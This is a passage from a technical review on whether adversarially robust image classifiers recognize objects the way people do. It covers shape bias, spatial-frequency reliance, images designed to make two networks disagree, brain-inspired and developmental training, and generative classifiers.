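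Geirhos and colleagues argue for the usual procedure of averaging the probabilities, which is the optimal way to combine them if all 16 categories are equally likely. They also point out that fitting a new classifier involves choices that could bias the result. But combining a network's probabilities optimally helps only if those probabilities are sensible, and they may not be for pictures so unlike the training photographs.

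The critique weakens claims about how far networks are from people more than it weakens the comparison between robust and standard networks, since both kinds went through the same procedure. But adversarial training could still change which answers a network defaults to when its confidence is low, so some of the small gain in κ might come from default answers that happen to be more like people's.

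### The range of detail used for recognition

Shape and texture are hard to define precisely. Spatial frequency, which describes how fine or coarse a pattern is, is easier to measure. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used a method called critical band masking to find out which frequencies people and networks depend on:

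1. They took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, turned them grey and reduced their contrast to 20%.
2. They added random noise at one of four strengths, limited to one of seven bands of spatial frequency. Each band was an octave wide, which means that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Some pictures had no noise.
3. Fourteen people and 76 networks named the objects.
4. For each band, the team worked out how much noise reduced an observer's accuracy to 50%.
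5. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to these results. Its width is the range of frequencies in which noise disturbs the observer.

Noise impairs recognition most when it falls in the spatial frequencies an observer relies on. If you need fine detail to recognize a bird, fine speckles over the picture will make that harder, but coarse blotches won't matter much.

People's band was 1.0 octave wide, about the same as in earlier studies of letters and striped patterns. The networks' bands ranged from 2.3 octaves for a transformer to 6.0 for a robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Noise therefore disturbed that ResNet-50 over a roughly 60-fold range of frequencies, compared with a twofold range for people.

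Adversarial training moved networks away from the human band. Across ResNet-50s trained with ten adversarial budgets from 0 to 5, the networks' band generally widened as the budget grew. This is a problem for the idea that robustness and human-like vision go together, because the networks became harder to attack but easier to disturb with noise that people can ignore.

Across all 76 networks, those with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias, and band width accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias. In robust ResNet-50s, however, shape bias rises while the bands widen, so adversarial training must increase shape bias in some other way.

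Part of the widening may come from the test pictures, which all had low contrast. Robust networks are poor at recognizing such pictures. If a network is only just above 50% correct without noise, weak noise in almost any band will push it below the threshold, and its band will look very wide. Matching the networks' accuracy before adding noise would help to separate this effect from any real widening.

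Removing frequencies from a picture can also give a different answer than adding noise about which frequencies a network relies on. Zhang and Zhu filtered photographs from Caltech-256 to keep only low frequencies, and a robust network recognized 71.1% of them, compared with 15.8% for a standard one. With only high frequencies, the robust network recognized 3.6% and the standard one 16.5%. This fits Kong and colleagues' finding that robust networks have fewer units tuned to very fine stripes. However, the benefit of robust networks on blurred pictures depends on the amount of blur, and Gavrikov found an average benefit of only about one point over several levels. A robust network may get most of its useful information from coarse patterns and still be easy to disturb with noise at many other frequencies.

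Subramanian's team suggested that narrowing a network's spatial-frequency band to match people's might make it more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with networks trained to imitate activity in human visual areas, which makes them somewhat more robust. They attacked these networks and measured how the attacks were spread over spatial frequencies, to see which frequencies the networks relied on. The more robust a network was, the larger the share of the attack that fell in the human band, between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98).

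The team then tried to produce the same robustness by changing only which frequencies the networks relied on. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that kept the structure in a chosen frequency band and scrambled the rest. Networks steered towards the human band were no more robust, and some were less so. Steering networks towards low frequencies made them slightly more robust, even though it changed their reliance on frequencies far more than imitating the brain had. Shao and colleagues concluded that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations, not the main cause of the robustness. Together with Subramanian's results, these findings suggest that a network can be robust without relying on the human band, and that steering it towards that band does not necessarily make it robust.

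### Attacks and the features people use

Attacks can also reveal whether a network relies on the parts of an image that matter to people. If it does, a successful attack should change those parts, such as a dog's head, and leave the background mostly alone. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues described a trade-off between the strength of an attack and its relevance to human perception. Qian and colleagues cite their study, along with Subramanian's, as evidence that robust networks may not use human-like features unless explicitly trained to. The robust ResNet-50 led Linsley's later comparison with people's maps of important regions, but even its match was far from complete, so the result is compatible with this view.

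### Judgements of similarity

Two observers can both say "dog" and see very different things, so researchers also ask people how similar pictures look, for instance by showing three and asking for the odd one out. They can then check whether pairs that look alike to people are also close together in a network's activations. According to Qian and colleagues, studies of this kind have found that neither larger networks nor different architectures significantly improve the match with people's judgements.

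Engineers use the distance between two images' representations in a network as a perceptual metric, an automatic measure of how different the images look. Adversarial examples and metamers make such a metric unreliable. Adversarial training reduces both problems, which is a good reason to try robust networks for this purpose. In 2025, Croce and colleagues reported that robust versions of CLIP can provide better perceptual metrics.

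To be a good similarity metric, a robust network has to be stable and also rank larger differences in the right order. Adversarial training doesn't directly teach it that ranking.

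## Category judgements on images where robust models disagree

When a robust network and a standard one disagree about an image, people tend to agree with the robust one. But in the largest test of images on which two robust networks disagree, people agreed with each network only about half the time, although people mostly agreed with one another.

### Why ordinary images can't separate good models

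Two networks that each classify 95% of a set of photographs correctly must give the same answer on at least 90% of them. As networks improve, there are fewer photographs on which they differ, even if they work in very different ways. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) gives the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the picture. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network could agree with people on nearly every photograph without using any feature of the animals.

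Golan and colleagues therefore create controversial stimuli, which here are images optimized so that two models confidently classify them differently. As in the monkey experiments, at least one of the models must be wrong about each image.

A person's answer can be much stronger evidence for one model over another when the models disagree about the image. Suppose model A predicts that a person will call an image "7" with 95% probability and "3" with 5%, and model B predicts the reverse. If we think the models equally likely at first, a single answer of "7" makes A 19 times as likely as B. For an ordinary 7, A might predict that answer with 99% probability and B with 97%, so the answer would make A only 1.02 times as likely as B.

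Ideally, an experimenter would choose each image by how much the response to it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the models. Golan and colleagues found this too difficult for complex networks without strong assumptions, so they used a simpler score. According to the Kriegeskorte Lab, a 2026 review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte connects recent methods for designing images to Bayesian optimal experimental design, the general theory of choosing experiments this way.

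The calculation assumes that one of the two models is right. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an interview about the review, Kriegeskorte points out that both can be wrong. One model might classify an image as a 3 and the other as a 7 when people see nothing recognizable in it. He adds that his team usually finds that all current models are wrong, some less than others.

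Controversial images also spare the experimenter from having to assume the right answer, because people are asked afterwards what they see. With adversarial examples, an attacker normally assumes that the right answer stays the same after the image is changed, which is false when the change is large enough to make a goldfinch look like a pineapple.

### How to make a controversial image

Suppose the aim is an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3. The simplest score is the smaller of two probabilities:

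c(x) = min{ p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) }

The score is the smaller of the two probabilities, so an image scores high only if each network assigns a high probability to its digit. If network A assigns a probability of 99% to a 7 but network B assigns only 10% to a 3, the score is 0.10. If the two probabilities are 85% and 80%, the score is 0.80.

Golan and colleagues let their networks judge each digit separately, so one network could detect both a 3 and a 7 in the same image. They therefore also required each network to reject the other's answer:

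c(x) = min{ p_A(7 | x), 1 − p_A(3 | x), p_B(3 | x), 1 − p_B(7 | x) }

A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a smoothed version of this score. If the score is still below 0.85 when the program can make no more progress, it tries again with new noise, up to five times. The team kept only images that scored at least 0.75. The search can fail, and it must fail if both networks assign the same images to each category.

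Starting from noise also ensures that any recognizable 7 in a finished image came from the networks. An image that began as a photograph could still look like the object in that photograph.

### Robust and standard networks on small images

Golan and colleagues compared nine models on MNIST digits and seven on CIFAR-10 photographs. For the digits, 30 people saw 720 controversial images (20 for each pair of models) and 100 ordinary ones. For CIFAR-10, two groups of 30 people each saw a different set of 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. Participants rated how likely each of the ten categories was to be present, from 0% to 100%.

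Images designed to make two standard networks disagree usually looked meaningless to people. One network confidently detected digits in such images even though it had also been trained on letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs, all labelled as containing no digit. When one of the two networks was robust to ℓ2 changes, the images showed traces of real digits, and people's judgements tended to match that network's.

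The table shows the average correlation between a network's probabilities and people's ratings. The last row gives the model that best predicted people's ratings overall in each experiment.

| Model | MNIST, controversial | MNIST, ordinary | CIFAR-10, controversial | CIFAR-10, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (small VGG; Wide-ResNet) | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget (0.3; 8/255) | 0.459 | 0.890 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
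| Robust, ℓ2 budget (2; 1) | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| Best overall (ABS; JEM-20) | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.351 | 0.827 |

On CIFAR-10, both robust networks did about twice as well as the standard network on controversial images but worse on ordinary photographs, where they also made more errors. On MNIST, only adversarial training with the ℓ2 budget clearly helped. The ℓ∞ network scored 0.459, within the range of 0.434 to 0.498 for the four networks trained only to label images, without adversarial training.

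ABS and JEM-20 both learn something about what images look like, as well as which label to give them. ABS has a separate image model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. JEM-20 is a hybrid that learns both to classify images and to estimate how typical they are. Kriegeskorte takes these results as evidence that human vision, too, partly works by imagining what could have produced an image. The CIFAR-10 results give less support to this view, because JEM-20's advantage over the robust networks came from ordinary photographs, and it was not significantly better on controversial images. No model in either experiment predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

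The CIFAR-10 ratings may include many guesses. In pilot tests, some people rated every category zero whenever an image looked unnatural. The team then told participants that every image would contain hints of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognize.

### Robust networks against each other

According to Reznik and colleagues, people often could not recognize anything in the images that Golan's team designed to make robust networks disagree. Such images reveal a difference between the networks and people, but they are a poor test of where each places the boundary between two categories. Classifiers learn to tell one object from another and have little training in recognizing that an image contains no object.

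In November 2026, Reznik's team published a larger test that avoids this problem by using an image generator, BigGAN, which had learned from ImageNet photographs. The program made each image as follows:

1. It took two robust networks and gave each a different target category, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
2. It gave BigGAN 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two categories, and BigGAN turned them into a picture. Two more numbers controlled the mixture, so the program had 130 numbers to adjust.
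3. It made 22 such pictures, showed them to both networks and scored each picture x by

   −log p_A(lion | x) − log p_B(race car | x)

This score is close to zero only if both networks are nearly certain of their targets. The search drew the next 22 sets of numbers from a range closer to the best sets so far, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds.

The search uses only the networks' outputs, so a network with misleading gradients would not appear more human-like just because the search had failed.

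The four networks were two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All were adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The eight categories were four animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). They form 56 ordered pairs, since an image that network A classifies as a lion and network B as a race car is different from the reverse. With six pairs of networks and three images for each combination, this gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. All contained object-like forms, though the team found some hard to describe.

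Sixty people took part online, and ten of them judged each image. They had unlimited time to choose between the two target categories and to report whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They didn't know that the two labels came from networks.

The table shows how often people's choices matched each network's on images made to target that network. The last column also takes confidence into account. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

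| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people | Score including confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.021 |

None of the four networks matched people's answers significantly more or less often than the 50% expected from guessing. This was not because people answered at random, since the majority choice of the other nine people who had seen an image predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Agreement with the networks was between 45.3% and 54.5% even on images that all ten people classified the same way, and between 48.0% and 52.6% when people said they were certain.

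The scores that include confidence were slightly more favourable to the models. They were significantly above zero for the two convolutional networks, so these networks' stronger preferences matched people's more confident answers a little more often than expected by chance. These scores were still far below the agreement between people.

### Does the design force results near 50%?

The design forces the networks' average agreement with people to be close to 50%, whatever people answer. Two networks disagree about every image, and a person has to choose one of their two answers, so each choice agrees with exactly one network. If one network in a pair matches 60% of people's choices, the other must match 40%. The four percentages in the table average 50.0%.

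But the design does not force each network to match 50% of choices. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants who followed the preferences of each of the four networks in turn, with about as much random variation as real people show. The network that defined the choices matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them on the images that targeted it. The other three would have to average about 38% to keep the overall average at 50%.

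The real experiment could therefore have detected a network that was much more human-like than the others, but it found none. For any pair of networks, people's choices split at most 57.9% to 42.1%, and no split differed significantly from an even one.

The simulation shows that a network with human-like category boundaries would have passed the test. All four networks must therefore misclassify many images that people classify consistently. But the 50% figure is a poor measure of how much they differ from people. If two networks each agreed with people on 99% of the images BigGAN can produce, the search would target the exceptions, and people's choices could still split evenly between them.

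### Robust networks that the search did not target

Images made to target other networks give a better measure of the gap. When Reznik's team tested each of the four networks on images made for pairs of the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the disagreement with people is therefore specific to one network, like the blind spots that Feather and colleagues found with metamers.

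The team also tested another 17 robust networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. These networks matched people's choices 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. On a scale where guessing is 0 and the agreement between two people is 100, the average network scores about 55.

The 17 networks agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. In Qian's comparison with monkeys, by contrast, robust networks resembled one another much more than they resembled the animals. The results may differ because Reznik's team selected images on which robust networks disagree.

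That selection also puts the networks at a disadvantage, because no one searched for images that would make people disagree with one another. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may also have weak points, which would be hard to find because such a search can't easily be run on a person. The gap of 14 percentage points is therefore specific to these images and would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs.

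More robust networks did not agree with people more. For each of two measures of agreement, the team calculated the correlation with network size, accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 networks, a correlation had to be close to 0.5 to be significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate link. But Feather's team also found no reliable link among adversarially trained networks in the metamer test.

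### What the test leaves open

Reznik's team tested no standard networks on these images, so their results can't show whether adversarial training moved category boundaries closer to people's or further away. Golan's results on small images suggest that it moved them closer, but those images were made without a generator to keep them looking like objects.

All 21 networks were also trained with the same ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Much of the best evidence that robust networks resemble people comes from networks trained with an ℓ2 budget, and Gaziv's team found that ℓ∞ networks were worse than ℓ2 networks at steering people's choices. Repeating the experiment with ℓ2 networks would show how much the norm matters.

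Another limitation is that people chose between only two labels. If the options were "container ship" and "tailed frog", people might all choose the ship because the picture is mostly blue, without recognizing a ship in it. Dujmović and colleagues made a similar argument about earlier experiments with few possible answers. Outright guessing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the networks did no better when people said they were certain.

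Reznik and colleagues conclude that robust models do not necessarily categorise images as humans do. Their data support this conclusion, which is also consistent with adversarial training covering only images close to natural ones.

### The range of images that a network puts in one category

It would be hard to find an image that one network calls a cat and another calls a horse if both networks reserved these labels for things that look like cats and horses. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues measured how widely a network applies a label. As described earlier, they turned random noise into images that a network confidently assigned to one class. They made up to a million such images and used principal component analysis to find how much the images varied in each direction. If λ_j is the variance in direction j, the effective number of dimensions is

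d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

Three directions with equal variance give d = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, then d = 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

The researchers call the difference between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each dimension had only two settings, 10 dimensions would allow about 1,000 images, and 250 would allow about 10⁷⁵.

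| Images assigned to one class | Accuracy under attack | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | – | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 0% | about 3,060 of 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10, moderately robust network | 43.2% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | about 70% | about 250 on average |
| ImageNet photographs | – | about 20 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 0% | over 130,000 of 150,528 |

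A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring images in the sample, gave smaller numbers for the networks, but they also fell as robustness increased. The decline appeared on ImageNet too.

The number of effective dimensions differs between classes as well as networks. In a network with 71.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, the images for "deer" had 80, those for "dog" 133 and those for "horse" 140. Some of these images looked like the right animal to the researchers, but none of the moderately robust network's images were recognizable for any class. No outside participants judged the images, so this is weaker evidence than Reznik's experiment.

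A standard network becomes confident after a small change to the noise, so the finished image is still mostly noise, and random noise varies in almost every direction. A very large count for a standard network, such as 3,060, therefore mainly means that almost any noise image is close to one the network calls a cat. An experiment with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, supports this interpretation. Images optimized to match "a photo of a bedroom" had about as many dimensions as images optimized to match a meaningless string of letters.

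For the most robust networks, the program had to change the noise much more. The average squared distance from the starting image was about 600, compared with about 512 between two unrelated noise images. The lower counts for these networks therefore depend more on what the networks respond to than on the starting noise. But the main directions in which their images varied overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than expected by chance.

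Salvatore's networks ranged from 0% to about 71% accuracy under attack, while Reznik's were all robust, at roughly 40% to 60%. This may partly explain why only Salvatore's team found a clear link with robustness. The two teams also measured different things. Adversarial training can stop a network from classifying noise as a lion without teaching it where people place the boundary between a lion and a golden retriever.

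## Other ways to make models robust and human-like

Adversarial training makes networks more robust and, on many tests, more like people. This alone doesn't show whether robustness makes a network more human-like, human-like features make it robust, or the training produces each separately. Networks that became robust or human-like in some other way can help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers have built networks that imitate the brain, trained networks on the blurry and noisy images that people often see, and turned image generators into classifiers.

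### A front end that imitates V1

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared how well 30 networks predicted V1 responses with how well they withstood weak adversarial attacks. The responses were recorded from 102 macaque neurons shown 450 images of textures and noise. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85. The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 best, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them.

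If a better match with V1 makes a network robust, giving a network a more accurate V1 should help. The team therefore built VOneNet, which replaces the first stage of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1. The model works in three steps:

1. It applies 512 filters at each position in the image. Each filter measures how well a small patch matches a striped pattern with a particular angle, size and stripe width. The team drew these properties at random from the ranges and frequencies that others had measured in monkeys.
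2. Half of the filters feed units that imitate simple cells, neurons that respond to stripes in one exact position. The other half feed units that imitate complex cells, which respond to the stripes wherever they fall within the patch.
3. It adds random noise to every unit, with a variance equal to the unit's response, roughly as in real neurons.

A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the stripes in the image shift by an angle φ, one filter's match is cos φ and the other's is sin φ. The unit squares and adds them:

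cos²φ + sin²φ = 1

The total is the same for every φ, so the position of the stripes doesn't matter.

The standard deviation of the noise is larger than the average response. The team scaled the activity to match the spikes that real neurons fire in 25 milliseconds, which average 0.324 for a typical image, so the standard deviation is √0.324, or about 0.57.

The rest of the network learned to classify ImageNet photographs in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples. The table compares versions of ResNet-50. The attack column averages over several norms and perturbation size limits, and the corruption column averages over 15 kinds of damage such as blur, noise and fog.

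| ResNet-50 version | Unaltered images | Under attack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Robust, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| With the V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| With the V1 front end, no noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |

VOneNet nearly matched the adversarially trained network under attack and lost much less accuracy on unaltered images. However, the ℓ∞ attacks had budgets of only 1/1020 to 1/255, compared with the usual 4/255.

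The last row is evidence against the idea that matching V1 makes a network robust. VOneNet predicted V1 about equally well with or without noise, but it lost most of its robustness when the team removed the noise. Matching the exact mix of filters found in monkeys also mattered little. The network was about as robust when the team drew the filters' properties evenly from the biological range.

Adding noise alone to the first stage of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of VOneNet's total improvement. A VOneNet trained with noise kept over half of its gain when the noise was switched off during the attack, so the noise must have changed what the later layers learned, in addition to making the attack harder.

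### Stronger attacks and simpler filters

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the V1 front end on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual choice for these small images. They also replaced it with a wavelet scattering transform, a standard mathematical tool that uses no brain data and describes an image by its patterns at several scales and angles. Each front end fed into a small convolutional network.

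| Network | Unaltered images | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| V1 front end, neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| V1 front end, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Wavelets, plain random noise | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| No special front end, adversarially trained | 58.1% | 31.5% |

Under this attack, the network with the V1 front end had an accuracy slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. That is still better than an ordinary network, which gets almost everything wrong, but far below adversarial training. Wavelets with noise came much closer to adversarial training but considerably reduced accuracy on unaltered images. With half as much noise, the wavelet network reached 56.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 20.7% under attack.

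Noise also makes robustness hard to measure, because it changes the gradient each time the attacker computes it. Dapello and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging ten gradients at each attack step. In Su and Kempe's tests, the V1 network scored 27.6% under AutoAttack but only 9.5% under PGD, so the AutoAttack score overstates its robustness.

These results don't make the biology irrelevant, because wavelets pick out stripes at different scales and angles, much as V1 neurons do. But a network can gain robustness from such filters without closely matching monkey neurons, and neither the wavelet front end nor the V1 one worked without noise.

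### Matching later areas of the brain

In 2022, Dapello and colleagues trained a network to name objects while making one of its late layers more similar to recordings from monkeys' IT cortex, a later stage of the ventral stream than V1. The versions that became more similar to IT agreed better with human behaviour and were more robust. The gains did not extend to object categories missing from the recordings. Because the team deliberately changed the similarity to IT, this is better evidence that similarity can produce robustness than a correlation across existing networks would be.

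Shao and colleagues studied networks trained in a similar way on human brain scans. Each network learned to name objects while making its second-to-last layer resemble activity in one of seven visual areas. Networks trained to match later areas resisted attacks better than those trained to match V1.

Any extra training task might make a network more robust. To test this, the method's developers trained some networks to match random signals and others to match real brain responses paired with the wrong photographs. The gains disappeared in both cases. The benefit therefore depended on how the brain responds to particular images, which is good evidence that becoming more brain-like made the original networks more robust.

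Steering other networks towards the spatial frequencies that people use had not made them robust, and Shao's team checked whether it had made them more like the brain. For every pair of photographs, they measured how much a network's two responses differed and how much the brain's two responses differed in the scans, then correlated these differences across pairs. Most steered networks were no better a match to the brain than an ordinary network, while the brain-guided ones were clearly a better match.

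The team also trained networks on photographs in which one frequency band was scrambled. Scrambling the band that people depend on for recognition reduced the networks' robustness, but scrambling the coarsest patterns, below 3.5 cycles per image, reduced it more.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in how the brain arranges categories. If all views of a dog produce similar activity, well separated from the activity for other objects, a small change to the image is unlikely to move the response into another category. Earlier work found that brain-guided networks have more compact and better separated categories, and that copying only the coarse arrangement of the brain's responses broadly reproduced the robustness gain. Researchers still don't know which parts of this arrangement matter.

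### Learning from blur and noise

In *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, Tong and Jang (2026) propose that human vision becomes robust through frequent exposure to difficult viewing conditions, such as noise, blur and partly hidden objects. People develop this robustness without adversarial attacks or brain recordings to learn from. If the hypothesis is right, training networks on similar conditions should make them both more robust and more human-like.

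Blur is especially common, both in peripheral vision and while the eye refocuses. It removes fine texture but leaves the overall shape, so exposure to it may lead the visual system to rely on shape.

In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight network architectures on only sharp photographs, mostly sharp photographs with some blurred ones, or an even mix of sharp photographs and four levels of blur. Networks trained on the even mix predicted neural responses in macaque V1 and V2 better than standard networks did, and responses in V4 and IT about as well. Adversarially robust networks show a similar pattern, with their clearest gains in V1. Training on the even mix also raised shape bias considerably, though not to the human level.

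The blur-trained networks also matched human brain scans better, partly because they were worse at telling images of objects apart when only the fine detail was left. Standard networks told these images apart easily, but people's early visual areas responded in much the same way to different objects.

Training on noisy images has similar benefits. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang et al., 2021) found that it made networks' responses more like human brain activity in both early and later visual areas, and made the networks a better model of how people recognize objects in noise.

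Networks that cope with blur do not necessarily withstand adversarial attacks. When Shao's team filtered some of the training photographs, in some cases keeping mainly the coarse patterns, the networks became no more robust to attacks. Training of this kind may improve the match with early visual areas and raise shape bias without protecting a network against adversarial examples. The comparison is indirect because the two teams used different networks and training methods.

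It is also unclear how much training on blurred images improves shape recognition. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that training on a mix of sharp and blurred images gave a network nearly human tolerance of blur, but little or no improvement in recognizing overall shape. This does not necessarily contradict Jang and Tong, because a network's shape bias can increase without its shape recognition improving.

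### Imitating how a child's vision develops

Newborn babies see a blurry world with little contrast or colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to alter a network's training photographs. At the start, the network saw photographs altered to imitate a newborn's vision. In one of the main versions, it then aged by two months with each pass through the training set. The program changed three properties:

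- Sharpness: the program blurred the photograph to match the visual acuity of a child of that age.
- Contrast: it split the photograph into wave patterns and removed those too faint for a child of that age to see.
- Colour: it mixed the photograph with a grey copy, using only the grey one for a newborn.

For an image w pixels wide and an acuity of x, the width of the blur in pixels is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x)

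In a 224-pixel image, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, while normal adult acuity (20/20) gives 0.3 pixels.

The team tested all the networks on sharp photographs. When they trained a ResNet-50 on 1.5 million images, one version of the method raised shape bias from 34% to 70% and accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. Stronger versions raised shape bias to 83% and 90%, and the one that reached 83% lost 4.3 percentage points in accuracy.

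Contrast mattered most, although earlier work had focused on blur. In a smaller experiment, contrast development alone raised shape bias from 34% to 73%, while sharpness development alone raised it to only 41%. Blur removes fine patterns even if they are strong, whereas the contrast step removes faint patterns at every scale. The strong patterns that remain tend to mark the outlines and large parts of objects.

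The order of training also mattered, as shape bias was lower when the team showed the network the same range of visual ages in random order. The blur study found little benefit in moving from blurred to sharp images, but it did not include changes in contrast or colour.

Lu and colleagues' training also improved the recognition of shape itself, which they tested with pictures in which parts of a scene together form a hidden shape. A model trained with the strongest version of their method recognized 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for a standard ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs also has a high shape bias, but it recognized only 14.3%.

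It also helped against attacks. Under the strongest PGD attack in the study, accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for a standard network. Adversarially trained networks did well against related attacks, but were only about half as accurate as the new network when strong noise turned random pixels black or white. They also took more than four times as long to train. Lu and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so the 39% could be too high.

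Here, robustness and a human-like preference for shape both came from imitating human experience, without adversarial attacks or brain recordings. The development of contrast contributed most to both. A common cause is therefore plausible, since a network that learns from strong, large-scale patterns might both prefer shape and be harder to fool with faint changes. The result does not show that the preference for shape made the network robust.

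### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier is trained discriminatively, meaning it learns which label to give an image. A generative classifier, such as ABS in Golan's experiments, instead computes how well each label explains the image. If all labels are equally likely in advance, the best choice is the label y that gives the image x the highest probability, p(x | y).

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, made classifiers from three programs that generate images from text: Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. None had learned to classify images. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and the team used them as follows:

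1. They added random noise to the test image.
2. They had the model remove the noise using a text prompt for one category, such as "A bad photo of a dog", and did the same for every other category.
3. They measured how far each result was from the original image, and repeated the process with new noise. The category with the smallest average error was the model's answer.

Parti builds an image piece by piece and can compute the probability of an image directly. The table compares the three generators with other networks. κ again stands for error consistency with people. People's shape bias is about 96%.

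| Model | Shape bias | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 57% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 21% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained with diffusion noise | 57% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78% | 0.18 |

The generators had much higher shape bias than the standard ResNet-50, but only Imagen's errors were more like people's than CLIP's were. The last two rows come from a test of whether noise, rather than image generation, produces the shape bias. Training a ResNet-50 on noisy images raised its shape bias to 78%, but when the test images were noisy too, its errors became less like people's.

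Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, offer a simpler explanation for Imagen's success: it works with images of only 64 by 64 pixels, which lack the finest detail. The team blurred the test images given to a large version of CLIP, which isn't generative. Without any change to the network, its κ rose from 0.28 to 0.37, well above Imagen's. Shrinking the images to Imagen's size and enlarging them again gave 0.35. Shape bias rose as well.

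The blur that worked best roughly matches the detail people can see in 200 milliseconds, which is how long they viewed these images. Part of the measured gap between people and networks may therefore come from differences in the detail each receives, not in how they recognize objects. However, blurring is unlikely to stop an attack, because an attacker can compute gradients through the blur.

The generators also differ from ordinary classifiers in size, design and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept these the same and varied only the training goal. They used joint energy-based models (JEMs), the type of hybrid that includes the JEM-20 in Golan's experiments. A JEM estimates how probable an image x and a label y are together:

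log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term on the right rewards the correct label, and the second rewards learning what typical images look like. The team trained 11 versions, from purely discriminative to purely generative, and compared them with people on six tests, including judgements of gloss, errors on altered photographs and the parts of an image that matter for recognition. A mixture was closest to people on every test, although the best mixture varied.

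The purely generative version did poorly on the tests that involve naming objects, which is unsurprising because it never learned the labels. The benefit of adding some generative training to a classifier is more informative. On gloss, the purely discriminative version matched people better than the purely generative one. An earlier study had found the opposite, but its two networks also differed in architecture.

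### Are generative classifiers robust?

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports that a classifier made from Stable Diffusion, with no training against attacks, was 79.5% accurate under an ℓ∞ AutoAttack. A JEM scored only 10.1%. JEM-20 did best overall in Golan's experiment on small photographs, so a JEM can match people comparatively well and still be easy to fool.

The result for Stable Diffusion may be too high. A diffusion classifier adds random noise and runs the model many times for one answer, which makes a thorough attack slow and difficult. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) describes a classifier for which exact gradients would require second derivatives. The main attack used approximate gradients, and the computation AutoAttack required limited the test to 512 images. A better attack might find weaknesses that these tests missed.

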